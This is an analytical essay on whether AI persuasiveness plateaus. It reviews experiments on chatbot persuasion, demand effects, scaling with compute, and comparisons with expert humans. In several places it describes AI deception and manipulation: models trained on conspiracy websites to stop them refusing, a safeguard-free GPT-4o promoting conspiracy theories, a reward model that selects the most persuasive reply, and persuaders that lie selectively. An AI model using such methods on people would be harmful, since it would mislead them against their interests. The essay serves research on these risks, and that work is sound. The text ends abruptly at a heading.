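Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, human or AI, received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without it (confidence interval 26% to 161%). This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in about 64% (1.81 / 2.81) of comparisons that were not ties. When GPT-4 had no personal data, the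 odds were 22% higher than with a human, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The original article concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive, because a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data gave a P value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that this value was miscalculated and should be 0.07, with an interval for the difference in odds from −3% to 128%. Personal data may well have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The same problem can arise in studies of successive models. Even if a new model significantly outperforms humans and the old one does not, the new model may be no better than the old one.

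The debates also lacked a neutral baseline. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had argued. The 81% is therefore an advantage over human opponents who, on average, made people agree with them less.

### Quiz takers

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025. Some chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while they answered ten questions with two possible answers each. For each question, the software secretly assigned the persuader at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People gave the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer that humans argued for 59.9% of the time. Because the assignment was random, someone who ignored the persuader would still give that answer about half the time, so the persuasive effect was about 17.5 points for Claude and about 10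 for humans.

People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. With Claude, the figure was 82% when it argued for right answers and 55% when it argued for wrong ones. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%.

On the first quiz question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than compliance with humans. It fell by about one point with each further question, while compliance with humans stayed level. Compliance with DeepSeek v3 declined similarly in a follow-up study. The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims, their compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, but rejecting a human's false claim had no detectable effect on compliance with humans.

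An average over ten questions therefore mixes trusting receivers with wary ones. The decline may not reflect a fixed ceiling set by receivers, because the design made Claude argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A persuader that could choose when to lie might keep people's trust longer.

### How demand effects could create a false plateau

Demand effects are a particular risk in persuasion experiments because someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that argued for the car charge can easily guess the study's aim. The control group talked only about cooking and had no such hint, so subtracting its average doesn't remove the bias.

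If politeness adds the same 4 points for every persuader, the measured effects are all too large, but comparisons between persuaders are still sound. Suppose instead that participants feel they owe the researchers a 10-point move, and go further only if they have really changed their minds by more than that. Three models with true effects of 3, 6 and 9 points will then all score 10, and this plateau will end only when a model's true effect is above 10 points.

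Demand effects can also produce a false rise before the plateau. For example, four models might each have a true effect of 4 pp, while participants who guess the study's aim add 6 points to their answers. If a third of participants guess it with the first model, two thirds with the second, and everyone with the third and fourth, the measured effects are 6, 8, 10 and 10 pp. Persuasion then seems to increase and hit a ceiling, even though all four models are equally persuasive.

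None of the referees' published reports on the election study mentions demand effects by name. It is also unclear whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The instructions that the authors quote in the *Peer Review File* called the AI neutral and non-judgemental and said the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), however, participants did know that the AI would try to persuade them. Perhaps they learned this elsewhere in the study. The wording matters because hiding the aim should reduce demand effects, while calling a persuader neutral may make people less wary and increase real persuasion.

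### Testing for demand effects

To test for demand effects, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted and measured how much their behaviour changed. For the car charge, researchers could tell some people in each group that they expect support to rise and others that they expect it to fall. Suppose support in the persuasion group ends at 59 with the upward hint and 55 with the downward one, and in the control group at 48 and 46. The lowest estimate of the effect compares the persuasion group given the downward hint with the control group given the upward one (55 − 48 = 7 pp). The highest does the reverse (59 − 46 = 13 pp). The true effect lies between these estimates if participants' own guesses about what the researchers want influence them no more than the hints do.

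Across 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, with about 19,000 participants, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and the researchers concluded that demand effects are probably modest. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about 3 points, which is small compared with an effect of 15 pp but about as large as an effect of 3 pp. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. Knowing this did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as expected did not consistently change them.

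Demand effects are harder to rule out in persuasion experiments, because fifteen minutes of argument hints at the researchers' aim more strongly than one sentence about what they expect. If participants have already guessed the aim, telling them adds nothing, and the test will show no demand effect even if politeness produced half the measured persuasion. Telling participants that the researchers expect them to resist the chatbot is more informative, because it could change what they think the researchers expect.

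Another test is a disguised follow-up. A few days after the chat, researchers send participants a survey under a different name, covering a dozen local issues, including the car charge. Participants who don't connect the two surveys have no reason to please the first team. A smaller effect may also mean that the persuasion has faded, so researchers can randomly assign half the participants to an openly linked survey instead, on the same day as the disguised one. The difference between the open and disguised results then estimates the demand effect. An ordinary follow-up gives weaker evidence, but about a third of the US election effect remained after 41 days, which counts against politeness as the only explanation.

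Real stakes discourage participants from agreeing with a persuader just to be polite. Quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues could win money for accuracy, so accepting an answer they thought was wrong might cost them the prize. But the incentive was small. The 50 most accurate of the 708 people with a persuader each won £10, an average of 71p per person, and anyone who had given up on winning could agree without expecting to lose money. Paying a fixed sum for every correct answer would be a cleaner test. For political causes, asking participants to sign real petitions serves a similar purpose.

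### Hiding or labelling the AI

Researchers can also vary whom participants believe they are talking to. In the debates and the quiz, participants were not told whether their partner was human, but about three quarters of those paired with GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, as did 91% of those paired with Claude. People with human partners did no better than chance at identifying them. Debaters who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with it after the debate. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or assumed that a well-made argument came from one.

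Randomly assigned labels can separate these explanations. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned people to see the message attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or without a label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved. Lin and colleagues cited this work in reply to a referee who had suggested that people might trust a machine to be objective.

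The result applies to single messages, and conversations might differ. The result is also weak evidence about demand effects, since participants can try to please the researchers equally whichever label they see. Labels that give people a specific reason for suspicion may have a larger effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

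### Who volunteers, and what payment does

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for paid research. One of Nature's referees argued that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. The authors agreed that effects may be larger in such people and said so in the article. In their exploratory analyses, effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among the politically involved, which suggests that the make-up of the sample matters.

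Researchers can correct for traits they have measured. Suppose a chatbot moves people who trust AI by 14 percentage points and others by 6. If 70% of the sample trusts AI, the average effect is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 6 = 11.6 points. If only 40% of the public does, the effect for the public would be 9.2 points. This correction doesn't work for unmeasured traits, such as willingness to listen to a stranger's argument. Recruiting a second sample differently, perhaps by post and for much higher pay, would at least show whether reluctant people respond differently.

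Paying participants also makes them more attentive. Americans in the election study wrote about 32 words in their first message and only slightly fewer in later ones. Campaigns can't count on such attention, but it helps a study of receiver ceilings, because a persuader can't reach the limit of someone who isn't reading. Still, a person who works through surveys for about £10 an hour may skim the arguments and change their views less than someone who cares about the subject.

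Some participants may not write their own replies. Salvi and colleagues excluded 20 debates that showed signs of AI-written or plagiarised text, and 13 more with incomplete or unacceptable answers. Keeping participants who use AI means measuring how well an AI persuades people who let another AI write their replies. Removing them afterwards can bring back the dropout problem, because a dull or irritating persuader may lead more people to cheat. Researchers can avoid some of this by asking for a short writing sample and excluding suspicious cases before assigning anyone to a group.

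## Comparing weaker and stronger models, and extrapolating beyond them

A single survey experiment estimates how persuasive one model is. To look for a ceiling, researchers repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models and plot persuasive effect against capability. For the car charge, they might randomly divide 6,000 residents among a control group and five chatbots, ranging from a model that runs on a laptop to the best one available. Each resident talks to only one chatbot, because being persuaded by one could change how they respond to another. Everyone gets the same topic, time limit and questions, and all the groups take part during the same weeks so that a news story about traffic affects them equally.

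Giving every model the same instructions may favor some models over others, because an instruction that suits one may hold another back. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told some chatbots simply to persuade and others to rely on facts and evidence. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of four models and raised the share of people who agreed with it by 20.4 percentage points (pp). With the instruction to use facts, it came last, at 11.0 pp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the instruction to use facts (20.3 pp) than with the simple one (17.4 pp).

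To compare models at their best, researchers would therefore try several instructions on each model, pick the most persuasive one, and test it again on new people. Without the second test, luck inflates the result. If four instructions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 pp, the highest estimate will be about 1 pp too high on average.

### What belongs on the horizontal axis

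Many researchers plot persuasion against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's main training. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For most commercial models, developers don't publish both figures, so researchers rely on outside estimates. Compute also leaves out most of what developers do after the main training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are plotted at the same compute, but the newer one moved opinions 3.5 percentage points further.

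A general capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, reflects those later stages and can be used for models of unknown size. But the benchmarks mostly test skills such as mathematics and programming. When xAI released Grok 4, it reported that the model scored 50.7% on a very hard exam of expert knowledge, about double the score of an OpenAI model from three months earlier. Yet Chen and colleagues found that Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive model in both of their experiments.

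A capability index may predict some kinds of persuasion better than others. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In most tests, another AI played the person being persuaded. The nine rankings agreed only weakly, and seven different models came first on at least one. Most tests of honest argument tracked general capability, but two of the three manipulation tests did not, partly because the more capable models often refused manipulative tasks and the researchers scored a refusal as zero. In a human experiment, manipulation could also seem to level off because the best models refuse to attempt it.

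Everyone can agree on a model's release date, and it suits questions such as how persuasive the models of 2028 will be. But it combines the effects of compute, data, post-training and developers' policies on refusal, so it can't show which of them matters. And if researchers test each model when it comes out, differences between models also include any change in the public between tests.

The shape of the curve depends on how models are spaced along the horizontal axis, and respacing them can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line. A bend is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. A true plateau is still flat after respacing, because the models further to the right are still no more persuasive.

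### Model size and single messages

In their 2024 study of single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasiveness across models with different numbers of parameters. They gave 22 openly available models the same brief instruction-following training, so that differences in post-training would not obscure the effect of size. They also tested two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 pp, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of size added 1.26 pp, or 2.9 pp for every tenfold increase in size.

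The researchers described this as sharply diminishing returns. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 pp, and gaining another 2.9 pp requires going to 700 billion. Yet a logarithmic curve never flattens completely, and they found no sign that a curve with an extra bend fitted better. They based their case for an "imminent ceiling" on task completion scores, which were already perfect for the largest models. After adjusting for these scores, they no longer found a statistically significant association between model size and persuasion.

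This adjustment is suggestive at best. The researchers had not planned it, and they could not randomly assign size or score. Larger models usually also scored higher, so the data could not separate the effects of size and score well. A message can also earn full marks and still make a mediocre case. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), softened the conclusion. The 2024 abstract said that larger models "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of such messages, and the later one said "may not".

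A scaling experiment needs many messages as well as many readers. In this study, the persuasiveness of messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 pp. The study used 30 messages per model, so each model's average would have a standard error of about 0.6 pp (3.4 / √30) even if millions of people read them. Conversations largely avoid this problem because each participant has a new one.

The persuasion gained from larger models also differed between issues. The gain was small on affirmative action, where messages had little effect, and larger on veterans' healthcare, where messages had more effect. An average across issues can hide a ceiling on some of them. If persuasion has stopped improving on half the issues and still rises by 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size on the rest, the average rises by 1 point per tenfold increase and shows no plateau.

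### The Levers study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* extended this work from messages to conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and academic colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The largest model was trained with about 65,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

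The overall gain was 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had trained identically for ordinary conversation, it was 1.83 pp. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was only 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85). This last group included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o even though their compute was far higher by outside estimates.

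The 2024 and 2025 studies found nearly the same slope, although one reported sharply diminishing returns and the other a reliable return to scale. A developer who increases parameters and training text in the same proportion needs ten times the compute for a model with about 3.2 times the parameters. The 2024 slope predicts a gain of about 1.45 pp from that change, compared with 1.59 pp in the Levers study.

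It is less clear that the line is straight. In the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers preferred a straight line unless a flexible curve predicted models left out of the fit significantly better. Among the identically trained models, the curve predicted better by 2.5 units of log score (standard error 1.3), which was not enough to replace the line. Results for Meta's Llama models also hint at a bend. Effects rose from 5.2 pp with 8 billion parameters to 8.0 with 70 billion and 8.7 with 405 billion. That is 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute for the first step and 1.0 for the second, a difference that could still be chance.

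The researchers also randomly varied other features of the conversations. The gains are averages measured on different sets of models, so they don't simply add together.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older, at the same estimated scale | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
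| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of the smallest Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the older GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. The instruction to use facts may have worked by leading the models to make more checkable claims.

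These gains came from the same kind of receiver, so the 6 pp effect of the unaided small Llama model was not a limit set by the participants. Testing only that model could have led researchers to mistake its effect for such a limit.

The reward model's smaller gain on commercial models has at least two possible explanations. Those models started from about 9.8 pp, against 7.3 pp for the open ones, so they may have been nearer to a ceiling. The researchers suggest instead that commercial models draft more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. Giving the reward model more varied drafts would help distinguish the two.

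### Newer models and further training

A comparison across model generations needs at least one model that doesn't change. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, in August and November 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points in August, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, raised it by 19.3 points in November. The newer models from OpenAI and Google also had smaller effects than their predecessors, but these declines alone don't show that persuasion had peaked.

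But Grok 4 took part in both experiments, and its effect fell from 18.8 to 12.0 pp. The experiments also differed in what the chatbots argued. In August they argued for the policy with everyone, and in November they argued against what each participant already believed. The newer models led Grok 4 by more than the old ones had. Claude's lead grew from 3.6 to 7.3 pp, and those of the OpenAI and Google models grew too.

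On the minimum wage, the three leads grew by 2.8, 4.8 and 1.5 pp, with standard errors of about 2.5 each. This is weak evidence that the newer generation was more persuasive and no evidence of a plateau. Grok 4 is also an imperfect basis for comparison, since some models may be better at arguing one side than the other. We also can't plot these effects on the same graph as those from the Levers study, because they measure the share of people who changed sides, not movement in points on a scale.

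In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) held model size fixed and varied the training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained a copy on examples of persuasive arguments, and trained that copy further on pairs of arguments to favour the more convincing one. The 835 American participants read either neutral texts or arguments from one of these three models or GPT-4, on ten political questions.

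Training on persuasive examples raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. The final stage added only 0.007. Readers of GPT-4's arguments changed their views no more than readers of the neutral texts.

Imitation may have worked here, after failing in the Levers study, because of the model's starting point. A model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites may still have needed to learn how to write a competent argument. The GPT-4 result is odd, given how persuasive that model was in other experiments. A team that tested only GPT-4 could have concluded that nobody would change their mind on these questions, even though a much smaller model with the right training did change minds.

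### Testing whether a curve is flat

The last training stage in that experiment looks like a plateau, but Dalmiere and colleagues point out that failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two models are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the extra gain runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the final stage may have added nothing, or more than three quarters as much as the stage before it.

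An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the two models differ by enough to matter. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the margin and one to reject a difference below the negative of the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers can call the two models equivalent for their purpose. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

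Suppose the margin is 1 pp and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for first ratings. If the two models are equally persuasive, researchers need about 6,900 people per model for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed.

The same test works for a slope. With a margin of 0.5 pp per tenfold increase in compute, the slope for the developer-trained models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* clearly fails. The estimate of 0.32 pp was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.6, so it includes both a decline and the full 1.59 pp. If the true slope were zero, an 80% chance of passing would require a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.76, which takes about 20 times as much information. Most of that information would have to come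 from more models, or models with more similar post-training, because extra participants can't average out the differences between a handful of chatbots.

Researchers who care about much stronger systems need a tight margin, because a slope of 0.5 pp per tenfold increase looks negligible but adds 4 pp over eight such increases. Passing the test would also establish only that there is a plateau, not what causes it.

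### A straight line and an S-curve

Even good data on current models are weak evidence about much stronger ones. Suppose today's best model has an effect of 10 pp. One forecaster draws a straight line that rises by 1.59 pp with every tenfold increase in compute. Another assumes a ceiling of 20 pp and draws an S-curve, 20 / (1 + e^(−0.318x)), where x is the number of tenfold increases from today. Today the S-curve is at 10 pp, halfway to its ceiling, and has the same slope as the line (20 × 0.318 / 4 = 1.59).

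| Tenfold increases from today | Straight line (pp) | S-curve (pp) | Difference (pp) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 0.1 | over 600,000 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 0.7 | about 13,000 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 | about 1,400 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 4.2 | about 360 |

The last column shows how many people the persuasion and control groups would each need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, again assuming a residual standard deviation of 20 points. The formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / d², where d is the difference in percentage points. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points would take about 627,000 people per group.

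Older models don't help, because the S-curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, so a model with a hundredth of today's compute also falls only 0.1 pp from the line. More precise first ratings would help somewhat. If they cut the residual standard deviation to 11 points, as in the car charge example, each group would still need about 190,000 people, more than twice as many as took part in the whole Levers study.

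Variation between models is an even bigger obstacle. In the 2024 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models' persuasive effects differed from what their size predicted with a standard deviation of about 1 pp. If future models vary as much, detecting a 0.1 pp difference would require averaging over around 750 different models at the same level of compute. The two curves are easy to tell apart after eight tenfold increases in compute, but nobody can test a model with a hundred million times today's compute.

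A lower ceiling would be detectable much sooner. If the limit were 12 pp, an S-curve with the same effect and slope today would reach only 11.7 pp after two tenfold increases, about 1.5 pp below the line. A study with around 2,700 people per group could detect that gap, ignoring variation between models. Scaling studies are therefore far better at testing whether persuasion is about to stop improving than whether it has a ceiling twice as high as current effects.

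The straight line can't continue forever either. In the car charge example, where the control group finished at 47, the line would reach the end of the rating scale after about 27 tenfold increases. Every forecaster who uses a bounded scale has to expect some flattening, but they disagree about where it starts and whether the receivers cause it.

### When stronger models leave the curve

All these calculations assume that stronger models will persuade in the same way as today's models, only better, but they might not. Current systems gain just 0.43 percentage points from personal information such as age, political views and a participant's reasons for an opinion. A system that understands people better might use the same details to work out which objection matters most to each person, and gain far more. It might also find strategies that no human persuader or earlier model has used, and whose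 effects are therefore missing from the data that forecasters fit their curves to.

Planning over many conversations would be even harder to foresee. A system might spend three weeks helping someone with their commute before it mentions the car charge. An experiment with one fifteen-minute chat can't measure differences between models in this skill, so even a perfectly flat curve would provide no information about it.

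Receivers can change as well. Hackenburg and colleagues say people may come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, though they consider the evidence weak so far. If that happened, the ceiling could fall while models kept improving, and a curve based on earlier data would overestimate persuasion.

Extrapolation deserves more trust if earlier forecasts made the same way were accurate. Before testing each new model, researchers could publish a forecast that states the expected effect and its margin of error, the topics, the kind of participants and how they will choose the instructions. They should publish forecasts from several rival curves. Retesting a few old models each time would show whether the participants had changed. Grok 4 provided a check of this kind by accident.

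One apparent success shows why predictions should be registered in advance. Extending the line in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* from 10.6 pp for the best models of early 2025 gives about 13.8 pp for models with a hundred times their compute. The effects of about 14 pp on British policies in 2026 are close to that prediction, but those conversations were longer and covered different issues, and nobody had specified beforehand which result would count as a test.

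A single correct forecast is weak evidence. Suppose a model with a hundred times today's compute has an effect of 13 pp, with a standard error of 0.5. Considering only this standard error, the result is about 35 times as likely under the straight line, which predicted 13.2, as under the curve with a ceiling of 12 pp, which predicted 11.7. Once the forecaster allows for models of the same size differing by about 1 pp, it is only twice as likely. Five independent models with similar results would raise the combined ratio to about 40. Even then, the results would rule out only a low ceiling, because the curve with a ceiling of 20 pp predicted almost exactly the same effect as the straight line.

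## Separating limits in the receiver from limits in the persuader and the channel

To find out what causes a plateau, researchers have to change one part of the conversation at a time: who persuades, how much the persuader can say, or who listens. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans is the best example so far, because they changed both the persuader and how much the persuader could say.

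### AI against expert humans

Until recently it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference, but this didn't establish that AI and humans were equally persuasive. Equal persuasiveness might have suggested a receiver ceiling, since very different persuaders would all reach the same level if the receivers set it.

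Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 receivers. They didn't tell receivers whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders belonged to five groups: random laypeople, laypeople who had won a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, debaters with extra coaching, and professional canvassers. The experts prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

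The AI's lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 pp overall, and 6.0 pp within the first experiment. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coached debaters were still 4.1 pp behind. Coached and uncoached debaters took part in different experiments, so coaching may not explain all of the narrowing from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp.

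The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. Their persuasive effect was 6.9 percentage points, and the AI's was 5.9 points higher.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%, a lead of 14.7 pp (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. Canvassing is mostly spoken, so the typed format may have made the canvassers less persuasive than usual.

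The AI's lead is much larger than the differences among human persuaders. Their standard deviation was about 0.7 percentage points, so a debater three standard deviations above average would have beaten the average by only about 2 points, about a third of the AI's lead in the first experiment.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment included a version of the AI that had to write like a debater, with a target of 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds before each one. The models didn't reliably keep to the word target, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first half of the data collection would get a new target of 42, the average it would need over the second half to finish at 51.

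| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that the debaters were limited mainly by how much they could write. A debater who sends 54 words every 95 seconds writes about 34 words a minute. Slow typing is a limit in the persuader, but it has the same effect as a narrow channel because most of what the persuader could have said never reaches the receiver.

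The software made this limit tighter than it had to be. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The slowed AI also differed from the unrestricted one in both message length and delay, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. In a typical conversation of six turns, the delays added up to about nine minutes of waiting, and receivers enjoyed these conversations less.

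A spoken contest would be a good further test of whether the AI leads because it produces more words. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, over four times the debaters' written rate, and a machine can't usefully speak much faster. If quantity explains the lead, most of the lead should disappear in speech. If it remains, the AI must also be choosing better arguments or expressing them better. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech and video to future research.

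Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* attributed the AI's success in the study to its speed and range of knowledge, and predicted that future systems would be more persuasive because both are improving. Extra speed is unlikely to help in text, though, because the AI already answers in under a second and people's reading speed would soon become the limit. Six messages of 294 words take over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, which is about half of a typical 14-minute conversation.

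### More claims, smaller gains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they carried more information. An automated fact-checker found about 37 checkable claims per conversation with the unrestricted AI and 12 with the slowed AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims (R² = 0.89). The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasion between humans and AI.

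Receivers' ratings support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much receivers had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points.

An R² of 0.89 is not decisive, because it describes only 13 averages and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. The researchers randomly assigned receivers to the slowed or unrestricted AI, but slowing the AI changed the delay and the length of messages as well as the number of claims. A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of claims and keep message length and delay the same.

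If claims do cause persuasion, comparing the two versions of the AI gives a rough estimate of how much each claim adds. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp per doubling if the curve is logarithmic. On that curve, the next 25 claims would add 1.9 pp and the 25 after that 1.3 pp, so a graph of persuasion against the raw number of claims would appear to level off.

Reading time sets a firmer limit. Doubling the claims to 74 would raise the AI's effect from 13.9 to about 16.5 pp, but at the same number of words per claim, the receiver would need nearly 15 minutes to read them, which is longer than the typical conversation. Models could save some of that time by being more concise, as the slowed AI was. Still, as models improve, their effect in such conversations might level off around 17 pp, even if the same receivers would move 30 pp over an afternoon.

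How much a better persuader could gain depends on why making more claims persuades people more. The researchers list three possible explanations that their data can't separate. If every claim adds a little, the persuader needs time to deliver them all. Alternatively, each person may have one argument that would convince them, which a long list is more likely to contain. In that case, a system that could guess the right argument might achieve the full effect in two sentences. And if people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, choosing better arguments may help very little.

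Researchers could test the second possibility by first asking people what worries them about the car charge. Everyone would then read five claims, with one group reading claims about their own worries and the other reading claims about a stranger's. If the first group were persuaded much more, it would mean that current systems waste most of what they write, and that the reading-time limit matters less than it seems.

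### Do facts set a limit?

If AI persuades with facts, perhaps it can only persuade people of things the facts support. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues along these lines in *Language models are persuasive* (2025). In recent experiments, he points out, evidence worked better than psychological tricks such as moral reframing, so there seem to be no magic words that control people. An AI could invent evidence, but then people would learn to distrust it. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, he notes, without gaining the power to make anyone believe anything. In a later commentary, which Techdirt quotes, he wrote that persuasion is ultimately limited by "what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

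Such a limit is a shortage of good arguments, and a persuader willing to make things up can escape it if receivers don't notice.

Most receivers in the expert comparison could not tell when a claim was false. Hackenburg and colleagues report that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with receivers' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² of 0.75) than counting all claims.

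These are correlations, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran randomized experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions.

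Costello and colleagues then told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 when arguing for it. The increase shrank partly because the model sometimes gave up defending the theory and argued against it instead. Even when it kept defending the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Requiring accuracy therefore limits a persuader with a bad case, though less than one might hope, because the model could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

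Stafford's argument is stronger for large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

His prediction that people will learn to distrust a lying AI is about the long run, which a single conversation can't test. Quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues became warier of Claude after they had rejected one of its false claims, but people have to notice a lie before it can make them warier. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose after the conversation, and it rose more among people the model had argued into a conspiracy theory than among people it had argued out of one.

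In the last of these experiments, refusals distorted the comparison between models. When told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points, all more than GPT-4o had with different participants. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14 points, because it mostly argued against the theories instead of promoting them. To catch this, researchers need to read the transcripts, or have a model check them, and report how often each persuader followed the instruction.

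### Changing the receiver

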